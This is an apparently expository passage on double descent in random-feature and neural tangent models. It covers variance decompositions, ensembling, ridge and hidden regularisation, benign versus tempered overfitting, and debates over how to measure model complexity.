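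How much variance is attributed to each source depends on the order of averaging. Suppose a prediction is the product uv, where u depends on the first layer, v depends on the training inputs, and each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variance is 1 and comes from the combination of u and v. Averaging over either factor gives 0 whatever the other is, which eliminates the variance. All of it therefore seems to come from the first layer if we average over u first, and from the training inputs if we average over v first.

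Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoid this ambiguity by giving each such interaction its own term. For two sources, this term is the variance they explain together minus the variance each explains alone. Five of the seven possible terms are nonzero in the random-feature model. The table shows which of these five diverge and how the other two analyses classify them.

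| Source of variance | At N = n, λ → 0 | Mei and Montanari | d'Ascoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer alone | finite | bias | first layer |
| Training inputs alone | finite | bias | training inputs |
| First layer and inputs together | infinite | bias | first layer |
| Inputs and label noise together | finite | variance | label noise |
| All three together | infinite | variance | label noise |

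The three analyses give the same total and differ only in how they group the terms. Both infinite terms involve the first layer and the training inputs, and one of them remains when there is no label noise, so label noise makes the peak worse but does not cause it. The error that remains after averaging over all three sources, which Adlam and Pennington call the bias, never increases with width.

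Whether Φ has a very small singular value depends on how the particular first-layer vectors and training inputs line up. A different first layer would push the prediction errors in a different direction, so the errors tend to cancel when the predictions of several networks are averaged.

### Averaging several networks

D'Ascoli and colleagues show that averaging the predictions of K random-feature models, trained on the same data but each with its own random first layer, divides the diverging parts of the error by K. In the noiseless example with n/d = 3 and N = 1.1n, a single model has an error of 1.5. The average of ten has an error of about 0.17, and the average of infinitely many about 0.03, the same as one infinitely wide model. The random first layer therefore accounts for about 98% of the single model's error, mostly through its interaction with the training inputs.

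Two networks with N units each have as many output weights as one network with 2N units. Doubling the width moves the threshold to n = 2N, so the pair has lower test error when n is near 2N. With very large training sets, the single wide network has lower error, although the difference is small when N is much larger than d. The pair also takes less compute to train, because the compute needed to solve for the weights grows faster than the number of weights.

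d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the prediction on a five-layer network trained on a simplified version of CIFAR-10, with ten numbers per image and two classes. They multiplied the network's output by a large factor to keep training close to lazy. Test error for one network peaked at about 30 units per layer, while the average of 20 networks had a roughly flat error curve beyond that width. With a factor of 10 instead of 100, which allows more feature learning, the averaged error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. The explanation therefore seems to apply to deeper networks under lazy training, but it misses something once the features change.

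Averaging over training sets also removes the peak. In Adlam and Pennington's analysis, combining k_P first layers with k_D training sets divides both infinite terms by k_P × k_D. They find that it is usually more efficient to average over first layers in narrow models and over training sets in wide ones. Averaging over first layers is more practical, though, because someone with several independent training sets would normally pool them.

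### Tuning the ridge penalty

A ridge penalty attacks the small singular values directly. In linear regression it changes each term of the variance from 1/s² to

s² / (s² + λ)²

With the penalty, each direction contributes at most 1/(4λ) to the variance, however small s is. The penalty also shrinks the weights, which adds bias. With independent features, the best compromise between variance and bias is λ = pτ²/‖b*‖². For 110 features in the first table, this gives λ = 22, so no direction contributes more than 0.011 to the variance. Without a penalty, the direction with the smallest singular value alone contributed about 4.

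The table compares the excess errors for n = 100, τ² = 1 and ‖b*‖² = 5, using the large-size formula for tuned ridge regression.

| Features p | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

With the best penalty, the peak disappears and the error rises with p as the bias grows. Hastie and colleagues prove that in this model the best penalty gives lower error than the minimum-norm interpolator at every ratio p/n. They also show that cross-validation, which tests each penalty on examples left out of the fit, finds the best value when the data set is large.

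For random features, Mei and Montanari plotted the predicted error for many values of the regularisation strength λ with n/d = 10, under strong and weaker noise. If we choose the best λ at each width, the error decreases steadily as the network widens. A peak in test error therefore indicates too little regularisation for that size of model, and can be avoided even when there are about as many weights as examples.

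Early stopping, which acts much like a ridge penalty, also avoids the peak. Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, calculate the test error of a random-feature model throughout training. Near N = n, the error reaches a minimum early, and the peak develops only much later. This supports the suggestion of Belkin, Hsu and colleagues that early stopping helped hide double descent in practice.

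### When more data raises the error

The threshold depends on the ratio of weights to examples, so adding data can bring a model of fixed size to it. In linear regression with p = 100 features, τ² = 1 and ‖b*‖² = 5, the excess error with 50 examples is 3.5, from a squared bias of 2.5 and a variance of 1.0. With 90 examples, the squared bias falls to 0.5 but the variance rises to 10, so the error triples to 10.5. The error is 11 with 110 examples and 1.0 with 200.

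The extra examples contain useful information. With the best ridge penalty, going from 50 to 90 examples lowers the error from about 3.1 to 2.0. But an interpolating model must fit each new noisy label exactly, and it has fewer spare weights with which to fit it. Mei and Montanari's formula gives the same kind of peak for random features without a penalty. At a fixed width, the error is highest when n reaches N.

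### Models with more than one peak

The test error of a random-feature model can peak twice as the number of examples n grows. Bodin and Macris find one peak at n = N, as before, and another at n = d. The second arises because purely linear features have rank at most d, so a model built from them would reach its interpolation threshold at n = d. The nonlinear remainders let the random-feature model fit more examples than that, and they act like a ridge penalty on the linear part. When the remainders are large, they hide the peak at n = d, so both peaks tend to appear only when the activation function is close to linear.

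Meng, Yao and Cao (2022), in *Multiple Descent in the Multiple Random Feature Model*, show that mixing different kinds of features has a similar effect. In a model with N₁ features from one activation function and N₂ from another, the error peaks at N₁ + N₂ = n if both kinds have similar scales. If the second kind has a negligible scale, the error peaks at N₁ = n. For scales in between, the error can peak at both points, giving three descents. With K kinds of features, there can be K + 1 descents.

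The neural tangent model of a two-layer network also combines two groups of features, one from each layer. Its test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, which is close to Nd = n when d is large. A second peak can appear at N = n, where the output-weight features could fit the labels by themselves. Meng and colleagues credit Adlam and Pennington with first demonstrating three descents in a tangent model. The peak at N = n should be milder because the first-layer features already keep the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix well above zero at that width.

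## Why test error falls again in wider models

Beyond the interpolation threshold, test error falls again as the network widens, then levels off at the test error of a kernel machine with the infinite-width kernel. The second fall therefore happens both because extra width removes the error from using a limited number of random features and because that kernel machine predicts well even though it fits every noisy label.

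### Extra width averages out the random features

Each entry of a random-feature model's kernel matrix K_n differs from its infinite-width value by an amount of order 1/√N. Together, these n² differences can shift the eigenvalues by order √(n/N). Near N = n, this shift is large enough to push some eigenvalues almost to zero, which causes the peak in test error. At N = 100n, the shift is about a tenth as large, and the eigenvalues stay close to their infinite-width values.

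The table shows how test error falls from its peak as the model gets wider. The values come from Mei and Montanari's formulas for the activation max(0, z), with n/d = 3 and λ close to zero. The target is linear with variance 1, and the label noise has variance 0.25.

| Hidden units per example, N/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.331 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.152 |
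| 100 | 0.029 | 0.083 | 0.112 |
| Infinite | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.108 |

The lowest error below the threshold is about 0.80, near N = 0.3n, so the second fall reaches a much lower error than the first. Most of the improvement comes early. Going from 2 to 10 hidden units per example lowers the error by 0.35, but going from 100 to infinity lowers it by only 0.004.

In the neural tangent model, the number of weights Nd takes the place of N. Montanari and Zhong prove that the test error of this model differs from that of the infinite-width kernel by at most

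(variance of the labels) × √(n/(Nd))

up to constants and powers of a logarithm. They compared the two in simulations with d = 20 and training sets of 46, 444 and 4,304 examples. In each case the tangent model's error was large near Nd = n, then dropped quickly to the error of the infinite-width kernel and stayed there. Montanari concludes that extra parameters do no harm in this model. Once there are many more weights than examples, making the network wider barely changes its predictions.

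### The infinite-width kernel fits noise one example at a time

The infinite-width kernel has only as much access to the data as its finite approximations, and it also fits the noise exactly. To see why this does so little damage, take the tangent kernel of max(0, z) with only the first layer trained and inputs of length 1. If t is the inner product of two inputs, the kernel is

K = t/4 + t arcsin(t)/(2π)

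The first term is the linear part and the second the nonlinear part. Recall that when n is well below d², the kernel matrix is approximately

K_n ≈ ¼ (XXᵀ + I)

where the rows of X are the n training inputs. Now consider a new input x. It is nearly perpendicular to every training input, so only the linear term contributes to its kernel values, and k(x) ≈ ¼Xx. The interpolator's prediction k(x)ᵀK_n⁻¹y becomes

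f̂(x) ≈ (Xx)ᵀ (XXᵀ + I)⁻¹ y

This is the formula for linear ridge regression with a penalty of 1, although the original problem had a penalty of zero. The nonlinear part of the kernel contributes an identity matrix that takes the place of λI, an effect called self-induced regularisation.

At a training input x_i, the list k(x_i) contains an additional 1/4 in position i, because x_i has an inner product of 1 with itself. This extra 1/4 changes the prediction by exactly the amount by which the ridge regression misses y_i. The interpolator is therefore a smooth linear function plus a narrow spike at each training input.

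The second term of the kernel determines the shape of each spike. At an angle of 26° from the training input, a spike has 64% of its full height, and at 60° it has 17%. Two random inputs in 784 dimensions are typically about 88° apart, an angle at which the spike has less than 0.1% of its full height. A wrong label therefore has a strong effect only on inputs very close to the mislabelled one, and in high dimensions almost no new inputs are that close.

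Bartlett and colleagues describe harmless interpolation in general as a sum of this kind, with a simple component that is useful for prediction and a spiky one that only helps fit the training data. Classical theory can explain the simple component's accuracy because that component does not interpolate.

The same split occurs in the random-feature model. Apart from a constant, its infinite-width kernel is a linear part with coefficient μ₁² plus a nonlinear part that contributes μ*² on the diagonal, where μ₁² and μ*² measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. The hidden penalty on linear regression is μ*²/μ₁², or about 0.36 for max(0, z). Putting this penalty into the formulas for linear ridge regression reproduces the last row of the table above. Mei and Montanari caution that this description is accurate only for very wide networks. At moderate width, the random errors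 in the off-diagonal entries are too large to ignore and can cancel part of the diagonal's regularizing effect.

### Tangent interpolation as polynomial ridge regression

Montanari and Zhong turn this argument into a theorem that also covers larger training sets. As in their other results, the inputs are evenly spread over a sphere and the first-layer vectors are random. Suppose n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for some whole number ℓ, and the number of weights Nd exceeds n by a sufficient power of a logarithm. For any target with finite variance and any λ ≥ 0, the following two methods then have nearly the same test error:

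- the tangent model with penalty λ
- ridge regression on polynomials of degree at most ℓ, with penalty λ + v

The polynomial method uses the infinite-width kernel with all terms above degree ℓ removed. The constant v is the total size of the removed terms and depends only on ℓ and the activation function. Up to logarithmic factors, the two errors differ by at most order (√(n/(Nd)) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1))) times the variance of the labels. The first term in this bound comes from the finite number of hidden units, and the second from treating the spikes as infinitely narrow.

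For max(0, z), v equals the smallest eigenvalue found earlier, which is 0.25 when n is between d and d² and about 0.09 when n is between d² and d³, where the model also learns quadratic functions. When λ = 0, the tangent model fits every label exactly and the polynomial method fits none exactly because its penalty is still positive, but the two make almost the same predictions on new inputs.

For n below d², the polynomials are linear functions and the theorem gives explicit numbers. The penalty on the linear weights, with inputs of length 1, is

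γ = (λ + Var σ′(G)) / (E σ′(G))²

where G is a standard normal variable. For max(0, z), the variance and the squared mean are both 1/4, so γ = 1 when λ = 0, in agreement with the calculation above.

Let r = n/d and s = √((r − 1 + γ)² + 4γ). For a linear target of variance F² and label noise of variance τ², the excess test error approaches F²B + τ²V, with

B = ½ [ 1 − r + s − γ(1 + r + γ)/s ]

V = ½ [ (1 + r + γ)/s − 1 ]

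In this example, F² = 1, τ² = 0.25 and r = 1.2. At γ = 1, s = √(1.2² + 4) = 2.33, so B = 0.380, V = 0.186 and the excess error is 0.380 + 0.25 × 0.186 = 0.43. The table compares this error with that of plain least squares on the d input coordinates, using the minimum-norm solution when n is less than d. The last column gives the error when the penalty is set to its best value, the noise variance divided by the signal variance (here 0.25).

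| Examples per dimension, n/d | Plain least squares | Tangent interpolation (γ = 1) | Best linear ridge (γ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.034 |

Plain linear regression has d weights, so its interpolation threshold is at n = d. At n/d = 1.2 its test error is still close to its peak. The tangent model has about a third of that error, even though it fits all the noise and linear regression does not. The hidden penalty keeps the tangent model's linear part from taking on the very large weights that cause the peak. By n/d = 8 there is enough data to estimate the linear weights well without a penalty. The tangent model's penalty of 1 then shrinks them too much, so it does slightly worse than plain least squares.

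Montanari and Zhong tested the equivalence with d = 500, the same signal and noise, and several values of λ. In one experiment they fixed n at 4,000 and varied the width N from 10 to 1,000 hidden units, and in another they fixed N at 800 and varied n from 100 to 4,000. The tangent model's error closely matched that of linear ridge regression with the predicted penalty. A two-layer network trained from suitably chosen initial weights had a similar error.

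The theorem is less informative when the test error is very small, because its margin of error may exceed the predicted value. According to Montanari and Zhong, the part of this margin due to finite width is negligible when n/d is much smaller than N^(1/3), where N is the width. For n/d = 8, that means a width well above 512.

### When an exact fit gives the lowest error

If the network already contains a hidden penalty, adding an explicit one may be too much. Mei and Montanari find that the answer depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

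ρ = F₁² / (τ² + F*²)

where, as before, F₁² and F*² are the variances of the linear and nonlinear parts of the target and τ² is that of the label noise. For very wide random-feature models there is a critical value ρ*. Above it, the test error is lowest as λ goes to zero. Below it, some positive λ is better. (The formal statement in their paper prints these two inequalities the wrong way round, but the discussion and the plots have them in this order.)

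Their formula for the critical value looks complicated. With r = n/d and q = μ₁²/μ*², it is

ρ* = (ω² − ω) / ((1 − r)ω + r)

where ω is the negative solution of

ω² + (rq − q − 1)ω − rq = 0

Moving all the terms that contain q to the right-hand side gives

ω² − ω = q [ (1 − r)ω + r ]

The left-hand side is the numerator of ρ*, and the square brackets contain its denominator, so the formula reduces to

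ρ* = q = μ₁²/μ*²

The critical signal-to-noise ratio does not depend on the amount of data. For max(0, z), it is 0.25/0.0908, or about 2.75. In Mei and Montanari's plots for n/d = 10, the best λ is zero at a ratio of 5, above this value, and positive at a ratio of 1/10, below it.

Ridge regression explains why the result is so simple. The best penalty for a linear target is 1/ρ, and the network already applies a hidden penalty of μ*²/μ₁². An explicit penalty λ can only increase the total, so the best λ makes up the difference when 1/ρ exceeds the hidden penalty and is zero otherwise. Ordinary linear regression with independent features has no hidden penalty, so some explicit penalty always helps there if the labels are noisy.

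The same comparison gives a critical ratio of 1 for the tangent model with max(0, z), because its hidden penalty is 1. In the table above, the signal-to-noise ratio was 4 and the ideal penalty was 0.25, so no positive λ would have improved tangent interpolation, even though it was not as good as the best linear ridge regression. A nearly linear activation function has a small μ*² and so a high critical ratio. It provides little hidden regularisation and is more likely to need an explicit penalty.

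With enough noise, interpolation in a wide network can be worse than ignoring the data. For random features with n/d = 3 and a signal variance of 1, the infinitely wide interpolator has an error of 0.028 + 0.32τ², where τ² is the noise variance. If τ² = 10, this is about 3.3, whereas always predicting zero gives an excess error of 1. Error still falls a second time as the network widens, but it ends above the starting point of the curve. With the best penalty, the wide model's error is about 0.78. In this example, interpolation beats the zero predictor only when the noise variance is less than about three times the signal variance.

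### Conditions for harmless interpolation

The inputs so far were spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. For other inputs and kernels, the outcome depends on how the variance of the features is distributed. Rotate the features so that they are uncorrelated, and let e₁ ≥ e₂ ≥ … be their variances. These are also the eigenvalues of the kernel, in the sense that they describe how strongly it responds to each independent pattern in the inputs. Montanari gives a general equation for the hidden penalty h of the minimum-norm interpolator, expressed per training example:

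e₁/(e₁ + h) + e₂/(e₂ + h) + … = n

Each term is the share L_i of the target's component along feature i that the model learns. This share is close to 1 for features with variance far above h and close to 0 for those with variance far below it. In an interpolating model, the shares sum to exactly n. If more than n features have positive variance, only a positive h satisfies the equation, so every overparameterised linear model has a hidden penalty. The penalty helps if the features that matter have variance above h and very many others have variance below it.

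Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, use the same shares in a formula for the test error, including the noise in new labels:

test error ≈ M × [ Σᵢ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + τ² ], where M = n / (n − Σᵢ L_i²)

Here v_i is the size of the target's component along feature i. The sum inside the brackets is the part of the target that the model fails to learn, and M is the factor by which fitting the labels exactly magnifies both this part and the noise. The formula comes from non-rigorous methods in statistical physics, but Montanari and Chen Cheng proved an equivalent result for features that satisfy certain concentration conditions.

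The number of unimportant features matters because it affects the factor M. The shares L_i always add up to n. If the model spreads most of this total over many features with tiny shares, the squares L_i² add up to much less than n, and M is close to 1. If it has to concentrate the total on about n features with shares close to 1, the squares add up to nearly n, and M is very large.

Suppose a target depends on ten features with variance 1, and there are n = 1,000 training examples. The model also has p unimportant features, which share a total variance of 100 equally.

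| Unimportant features p | Hidden penalty h | Share learned of each important feature | Share of each unimportant feature | Extra error from label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.051 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.0τ² |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.02τ² |

Both models fit all 1,000 noisy labels. With 2,000 unimportant features, fitting the noise adds as much error as the noise variance, about the same as for the nearest-neighbour rule. With 100,000, it adds only 2% of the noise variance, because each of these features receives too little weight to affect a new prediction much. However, the important features lose a little accuracy, since their share falls from 0.95 to 0.91.

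Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, had already proved precise conditions for this kind of outcome. They separate the k features with the largest variances from the rest and define two effective ranks for the remaining features:

r_k = (sum of e_i for i > k) / e_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of e_i for i > k)² / (sum of e_i² for i > k)

If p remaining features all have the same variance, both ranks equal p. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller. Now let k be the smallest number for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The part of the expected error due to noise is then, up to constant factors,

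τ² (k/n + n/R_k)

The first term is the error from estimating k important weights from n examples, as in classical statistics. The second is the error from absorbing the noise in the remaining features. For the total error to vanish as n grows, k must be much smaller than n, and R_k must be much larger. The total variance of all the features, divided by the largest single variance, must also be much smaller than n, or the hidden penalty would be too strong for the model to learn the target. In the example with 100,000 unimportant features, k/n and n/R_k are both 0.01, and their sum matches the 2% in the table.

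These requirements are hard to meet together, because the variances must fall slowly enough to leave many similar features but quickly enough to keep their sum small. With infinitely many features and fixed variances, very few patterns meet both. Bartlett, Long and colleagues show that variances proportional to 1/(i log^β(i + 1)) work when β exceeds 1, but that 1/i^α fails for every α above 1. Many more patterns work when the number of features is finite and grows faster than n. Adding a small, equal amount of variance to every feature is enough, even if the original variances fall exponentially. They therefore consider a very large but finite number of features to be the typical setting for harmless interpolation.

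Wide networks on high-dimensional inputs roughly fit this description. With d = 784, there are more than 300,000 independent quadratic functions of the input, or about 30 for each example in a training set of 10,000 images. But the theorem of Bartlett, Long and colleagues assumes that the features are linear combinations of independent variables, and tangent features are not, because they are all functions of the same d inputs. Montanari and Zhong's theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it requires inputs evenly spread over a sphere.

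### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The conditions above describe when the damage from noise vanishes, but a method that fails to meet them may still predict reasonably well. Mallinar and colleagues therefore classify methods by what happens to their test error as n grows without limit:

- Overfitting is benign if the error approaches that of the best possible predictor.
- It is tempered if the error approaches a higher but finite value.
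- It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, approaches that of random guessing.

This classification keeps the input dimension fixed as n grows, unlike the theorems for high-dimensional inputs. For kernel machines with λ = 0, the result depends on how quickly the eigenvalues e_i fall. If they are proportional to 1/i^α with α > 1, the limiting test error is ατ², so the excess error is (α − 1)τ².

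A short calculation gives this value. For large n, we can replace the sums of L_i and L_i² by integrals of 1/(1 + x^α) and 1/(1 + x^α)², multiplied by the same constant. Integration by parts shows that the second integral is 1 − 1/α times the first. Since the shares add up to n, their squares add up to n(1 − 1/α), and

M = n / (n − n(1 − 1/α)) = α

As n grows, the model learns the whole target, so only the noise term Mτ² = ατ² remains.

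In the cases that Mallinar and colleagues analyse, overfitting is catastrophic when the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i. They conjectured that this holds generally. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a general test using the effective rank r_k from above. Overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero as k grows, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/i^α, k/r_k tends to α − 1, which is also the excess error per unit of noise.

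The next table applies these results to inputs on a surface of dimension D. The last row assumes that the kernel can represent the target function.

| Method | Excess error as n → ∞ | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | τ² | tempered |
| Laplacian kernel, or tangent kernel of max(0, z), with λ = 0 | about τ²/D | tempered |
| Gaussian kernel with λ = 0 | infinite | catastrophic |
| Any of these kernels with a fixed λ > 0 | 0 | benign |

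Overfitting in an infinitely wide tangent model is thus never fully benign in a fixed dimension, but it does less harm as the dimension rises. On a line, every new input lies between two training inputs, and the noise in both of their labels affects the prediction. The Laplacian interpolator then approaches straight-line segments between neighbouring points, and its excess error averages ⅔τ². The formula τ²/D predicts the right type of overfitting but gives an excess error of τ², because it treats the kernel's patterns as independent Gaussian variables, which is a poor approximation on a line.

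Mallinar and colleagues checked the three types by fitting pure noise on spheres of several dimensions. As n grew, the error fell towards zero for a Gaussian kernel with λ = 0.1, levelled off for the Laplacian kernel without a penalty, and eventually rose for the Gaussian kernel without a penalty. For artificial features with eigenvalues of exactly 1/i^α, the measured error was already close to ατ² at n = 1,024.

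These limits can be misleading for a training set of ordinary size. In experiments by Belkin, Ma and Mandal, fitting noisy MNIST labels did little harm to the Gaussian kernel's test performance, although its overfitting is catastrophic in theory. Mallinar and colleagues find that the Gaussian kernel's error starts to rise at larger n when the dimension is higher. The slow growth of k/r_k in the general test may explain this. For this kernel on a surface of dimension D, k/r_k eventually grows roughly like k^(2/D). When D is 20, that is k^0.1, which only doubles when k increases a thousandfold.

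## Does a wider model count as more complex?

The double-descent curve plots test error against the number of trained weights. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues treated that number as the model's capacity, so the second fall in test error seemed to contradict the textbook rule that test error eventually rises with complexity. Researchers have since debated in several papers whether a model with more weights is more complex.

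It is unclear whether a wider model is more complex, because it can represent more functions but training returns only one of them. Suppose a random-feature model gains new features and keeps all its old ones. Every old interpolator is still available, with zero weight on the new features, so the smallest norm among the interpolators cannot rise. The chosen function may become smoother even as the set of available functions grows.

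Norms at different widths aren't directly comparable, because widening a model can shrink the norm without changing any prediction. For example, adding an exact copy of every feature halves the smallest squared norm, because each weight splits equally between the two copies. Dividing the features by √N, where N is the number of features, cancels this effect, but the norm is no longer guaranteed to fall each time the width increases.

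### Two ways of adding weights

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that several of the original double-descent curves combine two different ways of adding parameters. In the simplest case, random forests, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues first let a single decision tree grow more leaves. A tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so they then averaged increasing numbers of fully grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Test error followed a U or levelled off as leaves were added, and kept falling as trees were added. The second descent in the original curve began where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved or removed the peak.

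A random-feature model seems to have only one way of adding weights, but the minimum-norm formula hides another. When N exceeds n, the singular value decomposition writes the feature matrix as Φ = USVᵀ, where S is an n × n diagonal matrix of singular values. The prediction for a new input is then

b̂·φ(x) = (Vᵀφ(x)) · (S⁻¹Uᵀy)

The first factor is a list of n new features, each a weighted sum of the original N, and the second is a list of n fitted coefficients. Apart from a shift of the origin, the new features are the principal components of the original ones, the directions along which they vary most in the training data. With 10,000 examples and 100,000 features, the model therefore fits 10,000 coefficients. The other 90,000 features only help to determine the directions, which don't depend on the labels.

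Curth and colleagues tested this on 10,000 MNIST images. Test error fell and then rose as they used more principal components while keeping the number of excess features fixed. It fell as they added excess features to a fixed number of components. By switching between adding components and adding excess features at different points, they could move the peak in test error or create several peaks, even in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

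The theorems that put the peak at N = n concern the minimum-norm fit to all the features, so these experiments do not contradict them. A fit to the leading components works much like a ridge penalty, because it discards the directions with the smallest singular values, whose large weights cause the peak. The decomposition does not explain why the extra features produce better directions. We still need the infinite-width kernel and its self-induced regularisation for that.

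### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues also propose a different horizontal axis. A model with fixed features predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + s_n(x)y_n. For any set of m inputs, they define

effective parameters = (n/m) Σ_j ‖s(x_j)‖²

If a rule averages the k nearest labels, each label has weight 1/k and the count is n/k. For ordinary least squares with p parameters, the count on the training inputs is p. An interpolating model's prediction at each training input depends only on that input's own label, so its count on the training inputs is n at every width, but its count on new inputs can change with width.

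Label noise of variance τ² gives the prediction at x a variance of τ²‖s(x)‖². The effective number of parameters on new inputs is therefore n times the variance part of the test error, divided by τ², and we can compute it from Mei and Montanari's formulas. The table uses the activation max(0, z), n/d = 3, a linear target of variance 1, label noise of variance 0.25 and λ close to zero.

| Hidden units per example, N/n | Effective parameters per example | Excess test error |
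|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Infinite | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters falls as the width grows. The second descent in test error, plotted against this number, therefore runs from right to left, back down the right side of a U-shaped curve. Curth and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with forests, boosted trees and random Fourier features.

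The models with 0.3 and 10 hidden units per example have the same effective count, but their errors are 0.80 and 0.15. The difference comes from bias, because the narrow model cannot represent the target well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize the measure more generally in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, arguing that it is just a rescaled variance and contains no information about the target. Curth and colleagues themselves observe that extra features lower the whole U as well as shifting it to the left, so the error curves fold back onto a family of U-shaped curves rather than a single one.

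Wang and colleagues plot test error against the norm of the weights instead. For random features without a penalty, they show that test error and squared norm fall together along a straight line past the threshold. At equal norm, the overparameterised model has the lower error. In their formulas for linear regression with independent features, it has the higher error, so the norm alone does not determine the test error. With true weights of squared length 5 and noise variance 1, a fitted squared norm of 6 corresponds to an excess error of 1.0 below the threshold and 3.9 above it. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) also describes a regression model whose norm peaks as it gains features, although its test error does not.

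Another candidate is effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine well. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) found that it rises and falls with test error in linear models and in an 18-layer network of varying width. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains the second fall by saying that the data determine each weight less strongly as the number of weights grows. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression the measure does not decrease past the threshold. The disagreement probably comes from how strongly the data must determine a direction for it to count. If any information is enough, the count is n at every width above the threshold, but with a stricter cut-off it can fall.

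### A measure based on the features

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that effective parameters describe the fitted function, not the model. A complex model can return a very simple function, for instance when all its weights are zero. They measure the model through its feature vectors at two random inputs x and x′:

feature-similarity complexity = 1 − E [ cos² of the angle between φ(x) and φ(x′) ]

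If all the feature vectors are parallel, the complexity is 0, and the prediction at one input largely fixes the predictions at all the others. The complexity is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular, because the model can then adjust each prediction separately. For fixed features, the complexity does not depend on the labels, the ridge penalty or n. Allerbo and Schön prove that it rises with the degree of a polynomial kernel and falls as a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel gets wider.

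They repeated the random Fourier feature experiment with 1,000 MNIST images. The complexity rose with the number of features, and test error plotted against complexity still showed the second descent. They concluded that double descent is real for models with fixed features.

This result follows because the measure rises steadily with N, and plotting against any such quantity only stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis, which cannot remove a peak. In linear regression with p independent normal features, the average squared cosine is exactly 1/p, so the complexity is 1 − 1/p. With 100 examples, the threshold is at 0.99 and the whole second fall occurs between 0.99 and 1.

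The measure is also insensitive to the cause of the peak. Allerbo and Schön show that, after the feature vectors are rescaled to length 1, the measure's value on a data set depends only on the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The smallest eigenvalues magnify label noise at the threshold, but they contribute almost nothing to that sum.

Their criticism of effective parameters relies on the case where the labels are pure noise of variance τ², so the expected test error is τ²(1 + effective parameters/n). They infer that double descent can never appear "by construction" when test error is plotted against effective parameters. This is true for pure noise, but with a real target the test error also includes bias, so the formula alone does not determine the shape of the curve.

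### Networks whose features change

When both layers train, Allerbo and Schön compute complexity from the tangent features repeatedly during training and average the values, giving more weight to the steps that lower the loss most. They found no double descent in test error as this average increased, in two-layer networks trained on MNIST or on cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10. Beyond some width, the measured complexity fell as the networks got wider.

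Allerbo and Schön also suggest that the second fall in the original MNIST curve for two-layer networks may be an artefact of a switch in starting weights, because it begins exactly where Belkin, Hsu and colleagues changed from reused weights to random ones. The step size also changed there. It shrank by 10% after every 500 epochs below the threshold and stayed constant above it.

Two results suggest that the switch in starting weights does not fully explain double descent. The second fall in test error still appeared when Belkin, Hsu and colleagues used random starting weights at every width, although this control may have left the other training differences in place. Allerbo and Schön's own CIFAR-10 networks all started from random weights, and their test error still showed double descent as the number of hidden units increased. The objection does not affect the random-feature curves, because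 they come from an exact formula with no starting weights.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, 2024) measured effective parameters in two-layer networks trained on the same two CIFAR-10 classes. Past the threshold, the number of effective parameters fell with width on test images but kept rising on training images. Effective parameters and feature similarity therefore both suggest that very wide trained networks make simpler predictions on new inputs. The evidence from feature similarity is fairly thin, since Allerbo and Schön computed it from only 20 training images at a time. The second descent also does not require a fall in feature-similarity complexity, because random-feature models show the descent while that complexity rises.

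### Which form of Occam's razor survives

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues describe choosing the smoothest interpolator as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this changes what the razor applies to. Classical learning theory applies it to classes of functions. A method is guaranteed a small gap between training and test error only if its class is simple or if it trades some fit for simplicity. The newer version applies the razor to individual functions, so the method chooses the simplest one that fits the data.

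Networks that can fit random labels do not form a simple class, so the classical razor cannot explain why they predict well. It still holds as advice to anyone who wants the guarantee that comes with a simple class. The experiment also does not rule out the razor for individual functions, since a large class can contain a simple function that fits the true labels and a complicated one that fits random labels. But Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to good predictions.

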